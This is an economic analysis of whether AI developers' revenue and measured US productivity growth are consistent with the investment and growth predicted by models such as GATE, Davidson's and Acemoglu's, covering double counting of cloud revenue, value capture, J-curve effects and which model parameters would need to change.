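Suppose a bank buys $100 of access to Anthropic's model Claude through Amazon's cloud marketplace. Anthropic records $100 of revenue. It then pays Amazon $60 for the computers that run Claude, which Amazon records as cloud revenue. Adding the two companies' AI revenue gives $160, although the bank paid only $100.

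Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue flows through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so the overlap with their revenue could be large. Revenue can also overlap when a software company sells a product built on Claude, because its sales include money that Anthropic has already counted. To compare revenue with a model, we should therefore count only what the final customers pay.

The two developers also count marketplace sales differently. Anthropic includes the full value of its sales through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share in some channels, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026). If the partners kept a fifth of those sales, for example, Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by OpenAI's method would be about 10% lower, at $15.3 billion, which is still well above OpenAI's.

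Cloud companies rarely say how much of their revenue comes from AI. Microsoft is an exception. In January 2025 it reported an annual run rate of $13 billion for its AI business, up 175% in a year. OpenAI was then one of Microsoft's largest cloud customers, so adding this figure to OpenAI's revenue would probably count some money twice.

Cloud revenue can also make demand from final customers look stronger than it is. In 2025, Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure, about 1.6 times what its customers paid it, according to Reuters figures in Dina (2026), *'We must pay Google the difference'*. Investors supplied the difference, but a cloud company reports Anthropic's payments as revenue whether the money came from investors or customers.

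### What Wachter and Wachter's model requires

Wachter and Wachter's model requires $670 billion a year, or 40 cents on each dollar of $1,669 billion of AI capital. Not all of that has to be AI revenue, because it includes about $250 billion that the companies' capital already had to earn before the boom, from ordinary cloud services, advertising and shopping. Only the remaining $420 billion or so has to come from something new.

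On the other hand, the data centres' owners don't keep everything that AI customers pay. Developers spend some of it on researchers and sales staff, and the owners have to pay for electricity. If 60% is left for the owners' capital, customers would have to pay $700 billion a year for the new capital to earn $420 billion. The 60% is an assumption, but it is close to the 58% of Anthropic's operating expenses that went on computing and infrastructure in 2025. The two corrections nearly cancel, so $670 billion is a reasonable rough target for AI sales.

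Taken literally, the model requires more revenue, because capital receives only a third of the AI sector's output. Wachter and Wachter put that output at about $2.3 trillion a year after the boom, compared with $870 billion before it. A third is a standard capital share for whole economies but is probably too low for data centres, which employ few people.

Most of the planned capital isn't in use yet. The next table shows the capital stock for each year, using Wachter and Wachter's capex figures and assuming that each year's purchases start earning the following year. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

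| Year | AI capital in use | Required earnings | Increase since before the boom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 691 | 276 | 28 |
| 2026 | 899 | 360 | 112 |
| 2027 | 1,429 | 572 | 324 |
| 2028 | 2,162 | 865 | 617 |

In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together had sales of $27 billion, an annual rate of $108 billion. If 60% of that went to data-centre capital, it would supply $65 billion, more than half of the $112 billion required for 2026. Sales by other developers and improvements to existing products could plausibly supply the rest. So 2026 revenue isn't clearly too small for the data centres open that year.

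The required extra earnings are much harder to reach in the following two years, because they almost triple in 2027 and then nearly double in 2028. The 2028 figure is well above $670 billion because companies are buying most of the hardware later than Wachter and Wachter's simplified formula assumes.

Even a one-year delay may be too short for some projects, since a building can take more than a year to open. But there is little sign that finished capacity is idle. Anthropic took a $5 billion charge in the third quarter because it needed more computing hardware than expected and had to buy it at a premium, according to Deutscher (2026), *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*. A shortage of computing hardware may therefore be limiting some sales.

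### AI that nobody buys separately

Meta accounts for 18% of the capex in Wachter and Wachter's calculation and earns almost all its revenue from advertising. If AI helps Meta choose better adverts, advertisers pay more, but the increase is counted as advertising revenue rather than AI revenue.

Applied to Meta alone, the model implies that the company's new AI capital would have to earn roughly $70 billion a year after running costs. Meta's revenue in 2025 was about $201 billion, so AI would have to raise it by at least a third. Revenue grew by 22% that year, and two more years at that pace would be enough. But all of that growth would have to come from AI, and Meta's accounts don't separate growth due to AI from growth that would have happened anyway.

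Amazon and Alphabet have the same problem to a smaller degree. Some of their AI spending protects existing sales, for instance by keeping people from switching from Google Search to ChatGPT. Preventing a loss is a return on investment, but it won't appear as revenue growth.

### What GATE and Davidson's model predict

GATE has no market prices, but its AI revenue can be roughly estimated by multiplying the value of the work AI does by the share developers capture. The model starts with AI able to perform 10% of labour tasks. World wages are about $50 trillion a year, so that work is worth around $5 trillion if the tasks are typical. Current revenue of $131 billion is 2.6% of that. AI could be doing all of this work with developers capturing 2.6% of its value, or a tenth of the work with developers capturing 26%. Both are consistent with GATE's starting value of 10%, so revenue alone can't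 rule it out.

Davidson's model doesn't represent revenue either, but revenue can be converted into a share of cognitive tasks using his figure of about $500 billion a year of added output for each 1% automated. If developers capture a tenth of the value they create, $131 billion of revenue implies $1.3 trillion of value, or 2.6% of cognitive tasks. If they capture half, it implies only about 0.5%. Both figures are below the 6% at which Davidson expected investors to wake up to AI's potential.

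### How long would revenue have to keep growing?

Combined revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic grew about fivefold in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while capex by the four largest hyperscalers grew by 84%. Revenue rose from about 5% of that capex to 13%. But the dollar gap widened, because quarterly capex rose by nearly $100 billion and quarterly revenue by $22 billion.

The table shows how long revenue would take to grow from the latest combined run rate of $131 billion to two targets. One is the $670 billion above. The other is about $1 trillion, the amount customers would have to spend to pay for the 2028 capital stock if 60% of their spending went to its owners.

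| Pace | Time to $670 billion | Time to $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 (fivefold a year) | 12 months | 15 months |
| Third quarter of 2026 (48% a quarter) | 13 months | 16 months |
| October 2026 (8.3% a month) | 21 months | 26 months |
| October's $10 billion a month, without compounding | 4.5 years | 7.5 years |
| Nvidia's growth from $130 billion (65% a year) | 3.3 years | 4.1 years |
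| Meta's growth from $56 billion (28% a year) | 6.6 years | 8.4 years |

The answer depends heavily on which growth rate counts as recent. Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, but October's increase, if it continued for three months, would come to 48%. The recent slowdown comes from OpenAI. Landymore, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that OpenAI's run rate at the end of November was the same as two months earlier and about 20% below what the company had hoped for. Insiders blamed the disappointing debut of the GPT-6.2 models and said customers had not increased their spending.

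Wachter and Wachter write that if the investment boom is a bubble, customers might turn out to be unwilling to pay for more AI. OpenAI's stall could be an early sign of this. But Anthropic's revenue was still rising quickly in October, so customers may instead have preferred a competitor's product.

If past companies are a guide, growth will slow. Amazon took nine years to increase its revenue from $11 billion to $107 billion, and Meta took seven to go from $12 billion to $118 billion. Nvidia took only five for a similar increase, helped by the AI boom. Growing from $131 billion to $670 billion is rarer still, and took Amazon about nine years. These are some of the most successful companies in history, so a typical fast-growing company would take longer or never reach that size.

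Still, Anthropic has already grown faster than these precedents. Its revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025 and reached a run rate of $81 billion ten months later, which a forecaster relying on Amazon or Meta would have considered practically impossible. The target also applies to a whole industry, which can grow by adding companies. But repeating the past year's fivefold growth would mean adding more than $500 billion of sales in twelve months, and customers would have to find that money in their budgets.

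Some of the existing revenue is also fragile. Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and many of its largest customers have no long-term contracts. It estimates that 5–7% of this year's revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. In its latest filing, Anthropic warns that growth may slow sharply (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*).

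### Customers or investors?

Investors paid for most of Anthropic's spending in 2025, when revenue covered only 36% of its operating expenses of $12.65 billion. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue covered 97% of them. (Anthropic's net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026 looks like evidence to the contrary, but $72.4 billion of it was an accounting charge for the rising value of notes that can convert into shares.)

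OpenAI still depends heavily on investors. Its adjusted operating loss in the third quarter was $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion, so customers covered about 48% of its costs, up from 40% in the previous quarter. Landymore reports a larger loss, $13.5 billion, which probably includes costs that the adjusted figure leaves out. Customers paid for about 70% of the two companies' combined spending. Investors therefore funded most of these developers' spending in 2025, but no longer did by late 2026.

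Anthropic and OpenAI have, however, committed to spend more per year on average than their current run-rate revenue. Anthropic has $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, and expects to incur $451.6 billion of this by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). That averages almost $110 billion a year, about a third more than its run rate of $81 billion. OpenAI has committed about $750 billion by the end of the decade, according to 박's *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (2026). That is roughly $180–230 billion a year, depending on the exact end date, compared with a run rate of $50 billion.

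Both companies have money to fall back on. OpenAI had more than $130 billion in cash at the end of September. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it went public in November, enough to cover its computing costs for about a year, according to Cirrone and Chu (2026) in *Anthropic’s $1.3 trillion debut buys time to pay down future AI bills*.

These contracts make the hyperscalers' future revenue look safer than it is. Dina's article covers an earlier draft of Anthropic's prospectus, which listed $518 billion of infrastructure spending over a decade. Anthropic either could not cancel about 80% of that spending or had to pay it regardless of how much it used. But the hyperscalers will be paid only if the developer has the money, which depends on customers who have made no such commitment. Counting the hyperscalers' signed orders as separate evidence of demand would be another form of double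 counting.

In Cunningham and colleagues' economic loop, higher output finances more computing power. Anthropic is now close to funding itself this way, at least for its current costs. About half of OpenAI's funding still comes from investors who expect higher output later, so the loop could stop if they changed their minds, even if OpenAI's AI kept improving.

### How much value does revenue miss?

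Most people who use chatbots pay nothing for them. The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson ran an online experiment to estimate what these users gain. They offered Americans various sums to give up generative AI for a month, and users wanted $98 on average. Across 82 million regular users, that comes to about $97 billion for 2024.

This is an estimate of consumer surplus, the benefit people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. The main developers' revenue from generative AI in the United States that year was about $7 billion. The two add up to $104 billion of value, of which the developers captured around 7%.

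Stanford University's 2026 *AI Index* put the consumer surplus at $172 billion a year by early 2026. About half of OpenAI's revenue, or $20 billion a year at the third-quarter rate, comes from consumers. Dividing that revenue by the sum of the revenue and the surplus gives a capture share of about 10%. The calculation is crude, because OpenAI's revenue comes from the whole world and other developers also have paying users, but it suggests that consumers still keep most of the value.

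The surplus estimates may be too high. People often demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, and some may have named a high price without thinking much about how they would manage without it for a month. If so, a capture share based on these estimates would be too low.

It also provides little evidence about businesses, which supply the other half of OpenAI's revenue and most of Anthropic's growth. A company that pays $1 million for AI might save $1.1 million or $10 million, and its accounts don't show which. Developers could estimate the savings by charging randomly chosen business customers different prices and measuring how much they buy, but none has published the results of such a test.

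Price cuts can quickly reduce the share of AI's value that developers capture as revenue. Lower prices and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. For work that customers would have bought anyway, this moved value from Anthropic to them. Competition from open models, which companies can run without paying the developer, also tends to lower the share that developers capture.

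The economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in the United States kept about 2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, which suggests that low capture shares are normal. He counted extra profit rather than revenue, so the comparable share of revenue would be higher.

A low capture share is good for users but makes the investment harder to justify, because data-centre owners have to repay lenders out of revenue. If developers capture half of the value AI creates, revenue of $670 billion requires $1.3 trillion of value a year, a little over 1% of world output. If they capture a tenth, it requires $6.7 trillion, or about 6%.

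## How much automation is consistent with measured productivity?

US labour productivity, or output per hour worked, rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is 0.7 percentage points above its average growth rate over the previous decade. If AI caused the whole difference and did the tasks at almost no cost, GATE's formula implies that it took over only 0.4–0.7% of the tasks people had been doing. If AI instead saved people 15% of their time on each task it helped with, it would have needed to help with about 7% of tasks to produce the same gain.

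### Tasks and workers

The largest measured gains are in experiments on single tasks. Wells describes a 2023 trial in which the economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave writing tasks to 453 college-educated people and let a random half use ChatGPT. That half finished 40% faster, and the quality of their work was 18% higher.

Gains in real jobs are usually smaller. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied about 5,000 customer-support agents and found that an AI assistant helped them resolve 15% more problems per hour. But in a 2025 trial by the research group METR, 16 experienced software developers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Today's AI systems are far more capable than the ones in these studies, so the results may understate current gains. The developers' misjudgment is still a reason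 to be cautious about surveys that ask people how much AI has helped them.

In a late 2024 survey, Alexander Bick and colleagues found that American workers who used AI saved 5.4% of their working hours, or 1.4% averaged over all workers. With GATE's labour exponent of 0.65, output would have risen by about 0.9% if workers had spent the saved time on equally useful work.

The gap between 40% and 1.4% is mostly because workers use AI for only a small part of the week. Suppose someone uses AI for an hour and a half a week on work that would otherwise take two and a half hours. The hour saved is 40% of the time those tasks would have taken, but only 2.5% of a 40-hour week. Soto and colleagues add that a faster task may not make the whole job faster. If a programmer writes code more quickly but a colleague still needs a day to review it, the product isn't finished much sooner.

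### Firms

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. About 69% of the firms used AI, but 89% of executives said AI had had no effect on sales per employee over the previous three years.

To calculate an average, the researchers counted a gain of less than 5% as 2.5%, a larger gain as 7.5% and "no impact" as zero. The average gain over three years was 0.29%. The zeros are the weakest part of this calculation, because an executive whose firm gained 0.5% might well have answered "no impact". If every firm that gave that answer had gained 0.5%, the average would be about 0.7%.

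The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, and those in the United States expected 2.3%. However, 60% of executives expected no effect. Yotzov and colleagues show that their respondents predict their own firms' sales and employment well a year ahead, but the effect of a new technology is harder to predict.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) found larger gains. In late 2025, they asked 734 executives, mostly chief financial officers, how much AI had changed their firm's revenue and employment. Subtracting the change in employment from the change in revenue gives an implied productivity gain. If AI raised revenue by 1% and cut employment by 0.2%, for example, the implied gain would be 1.2%. The average was 0.6% for 2025, and executives' expectations for 2026 implied 1.8%.

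The surveys' results differ partly because their questions differ. Baslandze and colleagues count gains above 10% as 15%, while the highest value in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues is 7.5%. Baslandze and colleagues also measure revenue, which rises when a firm raises its prices, whereas the other survey asked about sales volume.

Adding up firms' productivity gains could overstate the gain to the economy. In Baslandze and colleagues' data, these gains are associated mainly with using AI to develop products and to reach or serve customers. A firm that uses AI to win customers from a competitor raises its own revenue per employee but lowers the competitor's, and total output may not change.

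Neither survey covers most of 2026, when AI developers' revenue grew very quickly.

### The wider economy

In the third quarter of 2026, US productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6%, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Forecasters had expected 2.8%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *U.S. Nonfarm Productivity Jumped 3.6%, Well Above Forecasts* (2026). But quarterly figures vary widely and are often revised. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first put second-quarter growth at 1.4%, but had raised its estimate to 2.1% by November.

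Annual productivity growth is a better guide. It was 2.2% in 2025 and 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, so it did not speed up even though AI developers' revenue grew about fivefold. Both rates are well above the 1.4% average of the previous decade, which Wells takes from the economist Erik Brynjolfsson.

AI is only one possible reason for the improvement. Wells also cites research by Pierre-Daniel Sarte and Jack Taylor of the Richmond Federal Reserve, who argue that productivity depends more on the age of the workforce than on new technology. They expect productivity to rise as younger workers reach the ages of 35 to 44. And if the baseline were a normal rate of 2% instead of 1.4%, there would be almost no improvement to attribute to AI.

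Comparing industries can help to separate AI from causes that affect the whole economy. Soto and colleagues sort industries into three groups by how much of their work AI could affect:

| Exposure to AI | Industries |
|---|---|
| High | Information, finance, professional and business services |
| Medium | Wholesale and retail trade, manufacturing, education and health services |
| Low | Utilities, construction, leisure and hospitality, transport and warehousing |

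Productivity has grown faster in the highly exposed industries, but the trends in all three groups have been fairly steady. If AI were already having a large effect, the gap in growth rates should have widened. Soto and colleagues would treat a widening gap as early evidence of gains from AI, though they warn that the industries' trends might differ for other reasons.

This comparison can rule out a large effect more easily than a small one. In Baslandze and colleagues' survey, even finance gained only about 0.8% from AI in 2025, and less exposed industries gained somewhat less. Normal variation in industry data could easily hide a difference of half a percentage point.

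### What GATE predicts

With GATE's default settings, world output grows by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves call extremely unlikely. Growth can exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% a year once AI has automated somewhere from 50% to 70%. Even with all three of the model's optional frictions switched on, one of which stops displaced workers from moving to other tasks, growth reaches 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks.

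These results depend on GATE's task formula, in which the tasks AI can't yet do limit total output. Epoch AI derived the default value of the substitution parameter, ρ = −0.65, from published estimates for whole economies rather than from measurements of how individual tasks combine.

Suppose AI takes over a share f of the tasks that people still do, with so many digital workers that those tasks stop limiting output. If capital stays fixed, output is multiplied by:

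- (1 − f)^(−1) if the displaced workers do nothing else
- (1 − f)^(−1.65) if they spread evenly over the remaining tasks

The first exponent is exactly −1 because labour's exponent and the size of ρ both happen to be 0.65, so they cancel. In the second case, each remaining task also gets 1/(1 − f) times as many workers, which multiplies output by a further (1 − f)^(−0.65).

GATE's supply of digital workers for the easiest tasks can fairly be called "unlimited". The default settings in *GATE* start with enough computing power to run AI systems for 10^28 operations a year. A digital worker on the easiest tenth of tasks needs less than 10^16 operations a year, a figure Epoch AI bases on software that reads printed characters. Using all the computing power on those tasks would supply more than 3,000 digital workers for every person doing them. GATE's starting world output already includes any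 gain from these tasks, so only further automation adds to growth.

The formulas give a level of output, while Potlogea and Ho's predictions are growth rates, which depend on how quickly automation advances. If the automated share rises from 20% to 30% in one year and workers move freely, output grows by about 25%. If the share rises by only one percentage point a year from 30%, automation adds about 2.4% to output each year. The world could therefore pass 30% automation with annual growth far below 20%. GATE predicts such rapid growth because its planner invests tens of trillions of dollars to automate quickly.

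### From productivity back to tasks

The formulas also give the share of the tasks people do that AI must take over to raise output by a given amount. For a 1% gain, that share is 1 − 1.01^(−1/1.65), or 0.6%, if workers move to other tasks, and about 1% if they don't. If ordinary capital eventually grew in line with output, the shares would be about 0.4% and 0.65%, respectively.

But AI often speeds up a task without fully automating it. GATE doesn't include this partial help, though its task formula can be extended to cover it. The table shows what share of tasks AI would have to affect to raise output by 1%.

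| Time AI saves on each affected task | Share of tasks needed if workers move | Share needed if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| All of it, at no cost | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| 40% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| 15% | 9.7% | 9.9% |
| 10% | 14.8% | 15.0% |

The share rises steeply because people still have to spend time on every affected task. Expensive AI has much the same effect. If an AI system replaces a worker completely but costs 85% of the worker's wage, it saves only 15%, so it belongs roughly in the 15% row.

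The next table applies the same method to the evidence. The last column assumes that AI saves 15% of the time on each affected task and that workers can move.

| Evidence | Gain | Tasks taken over, workers move | Tasks taken over, workers stay | Tasks AI helps with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yotzov and colleagues, three years to late 2025 | 0.29% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 3% |
| Baslandze and colleagues, 2025 | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.6% | 6% |
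| Baslandze and colleagues, expected in 2026 | 1.8% | 1.1% | 1.8% | 17% |
| US productivity above trend, year to third quarter of 2026 | 0.7% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 7% |
| GATE's default growth in 2027 | 23% | 12% | 19% | impossible |

The last entry is impossible because saving 15% of the time on every task in the economy would raise output by only about 11%. The GATE row is approximate, since capital would also grow in the model. That row also covers the whole world, while most of the other evidence is from the United States, where the gains from AI are probably larger than in most countries.

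The *GATE* paper cites an estimate by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo that automation changed the mix of tasks done by people and machines by about 10% between 1987 and 2017, or about a third of a percentage point a year. Even if AI caused all of the recent productivity growth above trend, it would be taking over tasks at only one to two times that pace.

These shares count tasks for which firms use AI, while GATE's automated share counts every task that AI could do. AI could therefore be able to do far more than 1% of tasks without contradicting the productivity data, if most firms haven't started using it for them. But GATE assumes no delay between capability and use, which is hard to reconcile with so much unused capability.

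### Acemoglu's estimate and its successors

Acemoglu forecasts AI's effect on productivity using Hulten's theorem, a standard result in economics. Under this theorem, when costs fall slightly on some tasks, total factor productivity rises by those tasks' share of total costs multiplied by the average cost saving.

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025), Acemoglu estimates that about 20% of US tasks are exposed to AI and that firms will find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those within ten years. That comes to 4.6% of tasks. With an average cost saving of 14.4%, productivity rises by 0.046 × 0.144, or 0.66%, over the whole decade. Wells quotes a lower figure of less than 0.55%, which allows for tasks that are harder for AI to learn.

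If AI took over the same 4.6% of tasks in GATE, output would rise by 5–8%, about 7 to 12 times Acemoglu's figure. The gap arises mainly because GATE's digital workers cost almost nothing to run, while Acemoglu assumes AI makes tasks only somewhat cheaper. The value of ρ matters much less when cost savings are small. In the table above, a 10% time saving requires about 15% of tasks whether or not workers move, and Hulten's theorem, which doesn't use ρ, gives almost the same answer.

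Some researchers have used similar methods with different inputs and reached much higher estimates. Yotzov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Misch and colleagues that applies Acemoglu's framework to Europe and finds a gain of about 1.1% over five years, roughly three times Acemoglu's annual rate. Wells reports that Alexander Arnon of the University of Pennsylvania expects AI to raise US productivity by 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075.

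At the optimistic end, *Estimating AI Productivity Gains from Claude Conversations* (Anthropic, 2025) estimates that current AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US productivity growth over a decade. It also uses Hulten's theorem, but with time savings of around 80% per task. Claude estimated those savings from 100,000 conversations without counting the time people spend checking its work afterwards, so 80% is probably too high for many tasks. Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs had earlier estimated a gain of 1.5 percentage points a year, which would raise productivity by about 16% over ten years.

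Acemoglu's inputs now look too low. His cost savings come from early experiments such as Noy and Zhang's, and his 23% comes from a study of computer vision, not language models. If firms could profitably use AI for half of the exposed tasks and saved 30% on each, the same method would give 3% over the decade. Executives in Baslandze and colleagues' study reported a gain of 0.6% for 2025 alone. That figure measures revenue per worker, so it isn't directly comparable with total factor productivity. However, more capital per worker explains only about 15% of the gains the executives expected for 2026. If those expectations prove right, the gains from AI will have exceeded Acemoglu's ten-year estimate by the end of 2026.

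The higher estimates have little support in the national data so far. Productivity growth is only 0.7 percentage points above its earlier average, and AI may not have caused all of that increase. But Briggs and Kodnani's forecast depends on firms adopting AI widely, so a shortfall now doesn't show that the forecast is wrong.

### What the statistics may miss

Brynjolfsson argues that official figures understate productivity in the early years of a new technology. Firms have to train people and redesign their work before they can use it well. The figures count the hours employees spend on this as labour but don't count the resulting knowledge as output. Measured productivity can therefore fall at first and then rise once firms benefit from the changes. Brynjolfsson calls this pattern the productivity J-curve.

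Suppose a firm with 100 employees asks two of them to spend a year redesigning its customer service around AI. Measured output falls by about 2%, although the firm has gained something valuable. If the new system later lets 100 people do the work of 105, productivity rises by 5%, and the technology's benefits look more sudden in the official figures than they were.

The survey by Baslandze and colleagues offers some support for this idea. When executives directly estimated how much AI had raised output per worker, they gave higher figures than their answers about revenue and employment implied. Their direct estimates for 2025 were close to the gains implied by their revenue and employment expectations for 2026. Baslandze and colleagues think the gap probably reflects a delay between better work and higher revenue, and improvements in quality that revenue doesn't yet capture.

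Executives may also overestimate how much AI has helped them, as the developers in METR's study did. Their answers for 2026 were forecasts, so the similarity to the 2025 figures doesn't show that revenue followed. A better test would compare these executives' estimates with their firms' actual revenue in 2026.

Brynjolfsson estimates that firms invest $9 or $10 in training and reorganisation for every dollar they put into data centres, software and other technology. At that ratio, $800 billion of hyperscaler capex would imply over $7 trillion a year of this hidden investment, almost a quarter of US GDP. Investment on that scale doesn't seem to be happening yet.

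The ratio gives a more believable result for the firms that use AI. In Baslandze and colleagues' survey, the median large firm planned to spend $258 per employee on AI in 2026, and the median small firm $357. Hidden investment of nine or ten times as much would be roughly $2,300–3,600 per employee, or 1–2% of what an average American worker produces a year. If it had grown from nothing to that level in two or three years, official figures would have understated productivity growth by up to about one percentage point a year.

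Adding one percentage point for the J-curve would raise the 0.7% gain in the table to 1.7%. That would imply that AI automated 1.0–1.7% of tasks in a year, far below the 12–19% needed for GATE's growth in 2027. The J-curve could therefore turn a small effect into a moderate one, but it can't explain most of the difference between GATE and the data.

Brynjolfsson thinks the upward part of the curve may have begun. In February 2026, he estimated that US productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, partly because a revision had removed 403,000 jobs from the payroll figures while output remained strong. The official figure, published in March, was 2.2%. Growth in later data was 2.1%, which doesn't show an upturn either, although the strong third quarter of 2026 could be the start of one.

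Official figures could also miss AI's effects in other ways. Soto and colleagues point out that statisticians often infer the output of services from revenue. If AI lets an accountant prepare twice as many tax returns and competition halves the price, revenue stays the same. Output will look flat unless the price index records the full fall in price. AI's contribution may also show up in a different industry from the one that paid for it, which makes comparisons of industries by their exposure to AI less reliable.

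GDP also leaves out most of what users gain from free chatbots. The *AI Index* estimates the gain to American consumers at $172 billion a year, or about 0.5% of US GDP. That is nearly as large as one year's productivity growth in excess of trend, but it built up over several years and includes entertainment and personal advice as well as work.

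## Which parameters must change when a model misses the data?

GATE predicts 50 to 90 times as much AI investment in 2025 as took place. The 23% growth it predicts for 2027 would require AI to take over tasks at about 30 times the current rate estimated from US productivity data. At least eight changes to the model would reduce one of these misses, but their effects on the date of full automation differ widely.

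| Miss | Change that could reduce it | Effect on the date when AI could do every task | Outside evidence on its size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too much investment | Investors think full automation less likely | Later if they are wrong, perhaps never if they are right | Surveys of investors; share prices and interest rates |
| Too much investment | Developers capture less of the value | Later, because they spend less | Experiments that vary prices for business customers |
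| Too much investment | Steeper adjustment costs | Later; spending itself could rise or fall | Chip prices and delivery times during rapid expansion |
| Too much investment | Higher discount rate | Later | Borrowing costs for data centres |
| Too much investment | Higher compute requirements | Later, even with the same spending | Tests of what AI can do after each increase in training compute |
| Too much productivity growth | A delay before firms adopt AI | Little direct effect, but AI actually does the tasks later | Records of AI use linked to firms' output |
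| Too much productivity growth | More negative ρ | Little direct effect; later if low output reduces investment | Spending on the remaining tasks as automated ones get cheaper |
| Too much productivity growth | Physical tasks need machines | Later, and dependent on robots | Robot costs; wages paid for physical work |

### Too much investment

With $50 trillion of wages at stake 10 to 15 years from now, bringing full automation forward by a year is worth roughly $24–31 trillion at GATE's discount rate of 5%. If only one parameter changes, it must take an extreme value to reduce that to $500 billion, the high estimate of actual AI investment in 2025. Investors would have to give full automation about a 2% chance, expect to capture about 2% of its value, or discount future income at 36–58% a year. GATE allows discount rates of 3–7%, and even at the 15% return that Wachter and Wachter assume,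 the year would still be worth $6–12 trillion.

The discount rate is probably the easiest of these parameters to check, because companies that borrow to build data centres disclose the interest rates they pay, and Alphabet's is well below 36%.

Investors' beliefs are harder to observe. GATE represents them through a planner that, when uncertain, considers several curves linking compute to automation, but the true curve always reaches 100% automation. *GATE* explains that Epoch AI kept this assumption because it mainly wanted to study the transition to full automation. A doubtful planner is therefore always mistaken, and its doubts only delay full automation. If real investors have good reasons for doubt, the model may need a curve that stops short of 100%, in which case full automation never happens.

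Similarly, an optional R&D wedge, which makes the planner undervalue research, could fit investment in 2025 but fit it badly in 2028. The planner makes one plan for the entire simulation and never revises it, even though research keeps yielding more than the plan assumed. Real companies would notice and spend more on research.

The hardware data suggest that GATE's adjustment costs are already too steep, which counts against raising them, even though chip factories take years to build. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip production*, total computing capacity from AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Under GATE's default settings, expanding the stock that fast would cost about $21 for every dollar's worth of hardware, even with purchases spread evenly over the year. Real buyers pay about $1.50 for each dollar of chips, including buildings and power equipment.

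Growth has slowed since the 2023 surge, but the capacity that chip makers add each quarter still grows about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. If the whole stock grew at that pace, GATE's formula would still give a cost of about $14 per dollar of hardware. Expansion may have been cheap partly because chip makers shifted factory capacity to AI chips from other products, which gets harder as AI's share of chip production rises. Still, anyone who raises adjustment costs to fix the investment figure has to explain why the actual expansion cost so little.

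Compute requirements have the most direct effect on dates. GATE starts new automation at a fixed fraction of the distance to full automation, so raising the full-automation requirement from the default of 10^36.5 FLOP to the maximum of 10^41 also raises the starting threshold about 100-fold. Because the payoff is then more distant, the planner has less reason to spend heavily in 2025, although it will eventually need much more hardware.

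A wrong prediction for investment may also come from the model's mechanisms rather than its parameter values. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) uses another integrated model, DICE-AI, to calculate the best share of output to invest in AI over time. If AI only speeds up innovation, that share falls because new ideas get harder to find. If AI only automates tasks, the share generally rises because the benefits of automation build up slowly. With both effects, it falls, then rises. GATE includes automation but not AI's effect on innovation in the wider economy, so changing its parameters can't show how much that omission matters.

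### Two futures with the same private value

Suppose full automation would be worth $50 trillion a year. An investor who gives it a 2% chance and expects to capture all of the value puts the expected private value at $1 trillion a year. So does an investor who gives it a 20% chance and expects to capture a tenth of the value. If the two face the same costs, they will invest the same amount.

If the first investor is right, full automation is a remote possibility and the $1 trillion is the whole expected gain, so investors have no reason to spend too little. If the second is right, full automation is ten times as likely and its expected value is $10 trillion a year, of which $9 trillion goes to people other than the investors. The world would then be investing far too little, at least if we ignore the harms AI might do. Governments would also have much more reason to prepare for job losses.

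An investor who is certain of full automation and expects to capture all of the gain, but thinks automation is 41 years away, would also value a year's gain at about $1 trillion today, using a 10% discount rate.

A good estimate of the share of AI's value that developers capture would be very useful. Consumer surplus studies suggest that they capture roughly a tenth of the value of chatbots. If that share also held for full automation, a private value of $1 trillion would imply a 20% chance of full automation, whereas a 2% share would imply certainty. But today's share may be a poor guide to the share under full automation. A single dominant developer could charge far more for AI that does everything, while competition from open models could push prices close to the cost of running them. Experiments with business prices would measure only today's share, so researchers would still have to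 ask investors what share they expect developers to capture later.

### Too much productivity growth

Neither GATE nor Davidson's model has a parameter for how long firms take to use AI that already works. Cunningham and colleagues separate the two ideas in their definition of research automation, where people may keep doing work that AI could do at the same cost because of slow diffusion or regulation. A simple version of the missing parameter would be:

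tasks newly automated in a year = adoption rate × (tasks AI could do − tasks firms already use it for)

If firms adopted AI for only a tenth of the tasks it became able to do in 2027, the direct gain in output would be about 2%, compared with GATE's 23%.

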